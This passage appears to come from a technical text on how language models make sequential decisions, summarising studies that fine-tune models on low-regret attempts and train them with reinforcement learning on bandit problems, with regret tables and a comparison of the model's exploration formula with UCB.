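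*When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tests a related skill in newer models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT 5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models follow building instructions from different speakers and learn after each attempt whether they built the right structure. Inferring more from the context than the words state always helps with one speaker, but with another the literal reading is right in eight of twelve cases. The models have to learn from feedback how far to trust their inferences about each speaker. This resembles learning how reliable an expert is, but the experiment doesn't measure regret, and twelve cases are too few to show whether a model keeps a long record.

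Reasoning doesn't guarantee good decisions. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) describe a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model fails to act on what it knows. They also find that models explore too little, and they address both problems by training models on their own written reasoning, with rewards from the task. Expert advice requires no exploration, because the learner sees every expert's loss, but a model that tallies those losses correctly could still fail to act on them.

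### Training language models on regret

Regret can serve as a training signal for language models as well as for small networks. A method by Park, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, works as follows:

1. the model plays the same decision problem several times, writing out its reasoning;
2. the researchers calculate the regret of each attempt;
3. they fine-tune the model on the attempts with the lowest regret, including the reasoning;
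4. they repeat the process with the new model.

The model therefore learns from its own best attempts, without an algorithm to copy. Some of those attempts had low regret only by luck. But luck varies unpredictably from problem to problem, so training on many problems should mostly reinforce behavior that helps in general.

They trained Gemma-2-9b-it, a small open-weight model, on 25-round games with three actions and tested it on 50-round games. They gave it the results of every action, as in expert advice. The table shows its average regret, with the highest regret from 50 runs in brackets.

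| Rewards | Before training | After training | FTRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 20.6 (137) | 20.5 (93) | 28.0 (50) |
| Uniform | 28.5 (227) | 12.1 (122) | 38.9 (55) |
| Sine wave | 18.0 (187) | 13.3 (140) | 12.3 (54) |

Training clearly lowered average regret in two of the three cases, left it almost unchanged on Gaussian rewards, and lowered maximum regret in all three. On random rewards, the trained model had lower average regret than FTRL, but its highest regret was about twice FTRL's or more. An algorithm with a regret guarantee is meant to prevent runs this bad, so the averages alone would make the trained model look too good. GPT-4o mini, a stronger model, improved less on average, but its highest regret on uniform rewards fell from 71 to 40, about the same as FTRL's.

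The evidence is weaker for bandit problems, in which the model sees only the reward of the action it chose. The average regret of Gemma-2-9b-it and Qwen3-8B fell after training. But Park and colleagues compared the distributions of final regret before and after, on a type of reward not used in training, and the p-value was 0.28 for both models, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined how training changes a model's choices in bandit problems. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, and let them reason step by step. One version's reward was based on regret and ranged from 1 for choosing the best of five arms to 0 for the worst. Another version was rewarded for making the same choice as UCB, a standard algorithm that adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average reward.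 The table shows the results for the larger model on 64 new problems of 300 rounds.

| | Chose the best arm | Chose the arm with the best average so far | Never chose the best arm after round 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63% | 65% | 0% |
| Trained on regret | 81% | 96% | 6% |
| Trained to match UCB | 86% | 97% | 9% |
| UCB | 81% | 95% | 5% |

Both trained versions chose the best arm far more often than the original model, but they sometimes permanently stopped choosing it, which the original never did. The differences from UCB are small, since 6% is four problems and 5% is three. The difference from the original model is clearer, and shows that a lower average regret can hide a new kind of failure.

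The version that learned to match UCB also wrote down a formula for its choices. If $Q_a$ is arm $a$'s average reward, $N_a$ the number of times the model has chosen it and $t$ the round, the two formulas are

$$\text{UCB: } Q_a + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_a}}, \qquad \text{model: } Q_a + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln (N_a+1)}{N_a}}.$$

Under UCB, the bonus of a neglected arm keeps growing, so the algorithm eventually tries it again. With $C = 0.5$, an arm that UCB has chosen four times has a bonus of 0.49 in round 50 and 0.60 in round 300. In the model's formula, the bonus stays at 0.32 until the model chooses the arm again, which it may never do.

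The model's formula appeared in 98% of its explanations and predicted its choices better than UCB did. A regret curve alone would not have revealed the formula, since the model often did as well as UCB or better. But the model did not follow the formula exactly. Chen and colleagues found frequent arithmetic errors, and when the model departed from its formula, it chose the arm with the best average more than 86% of the time.
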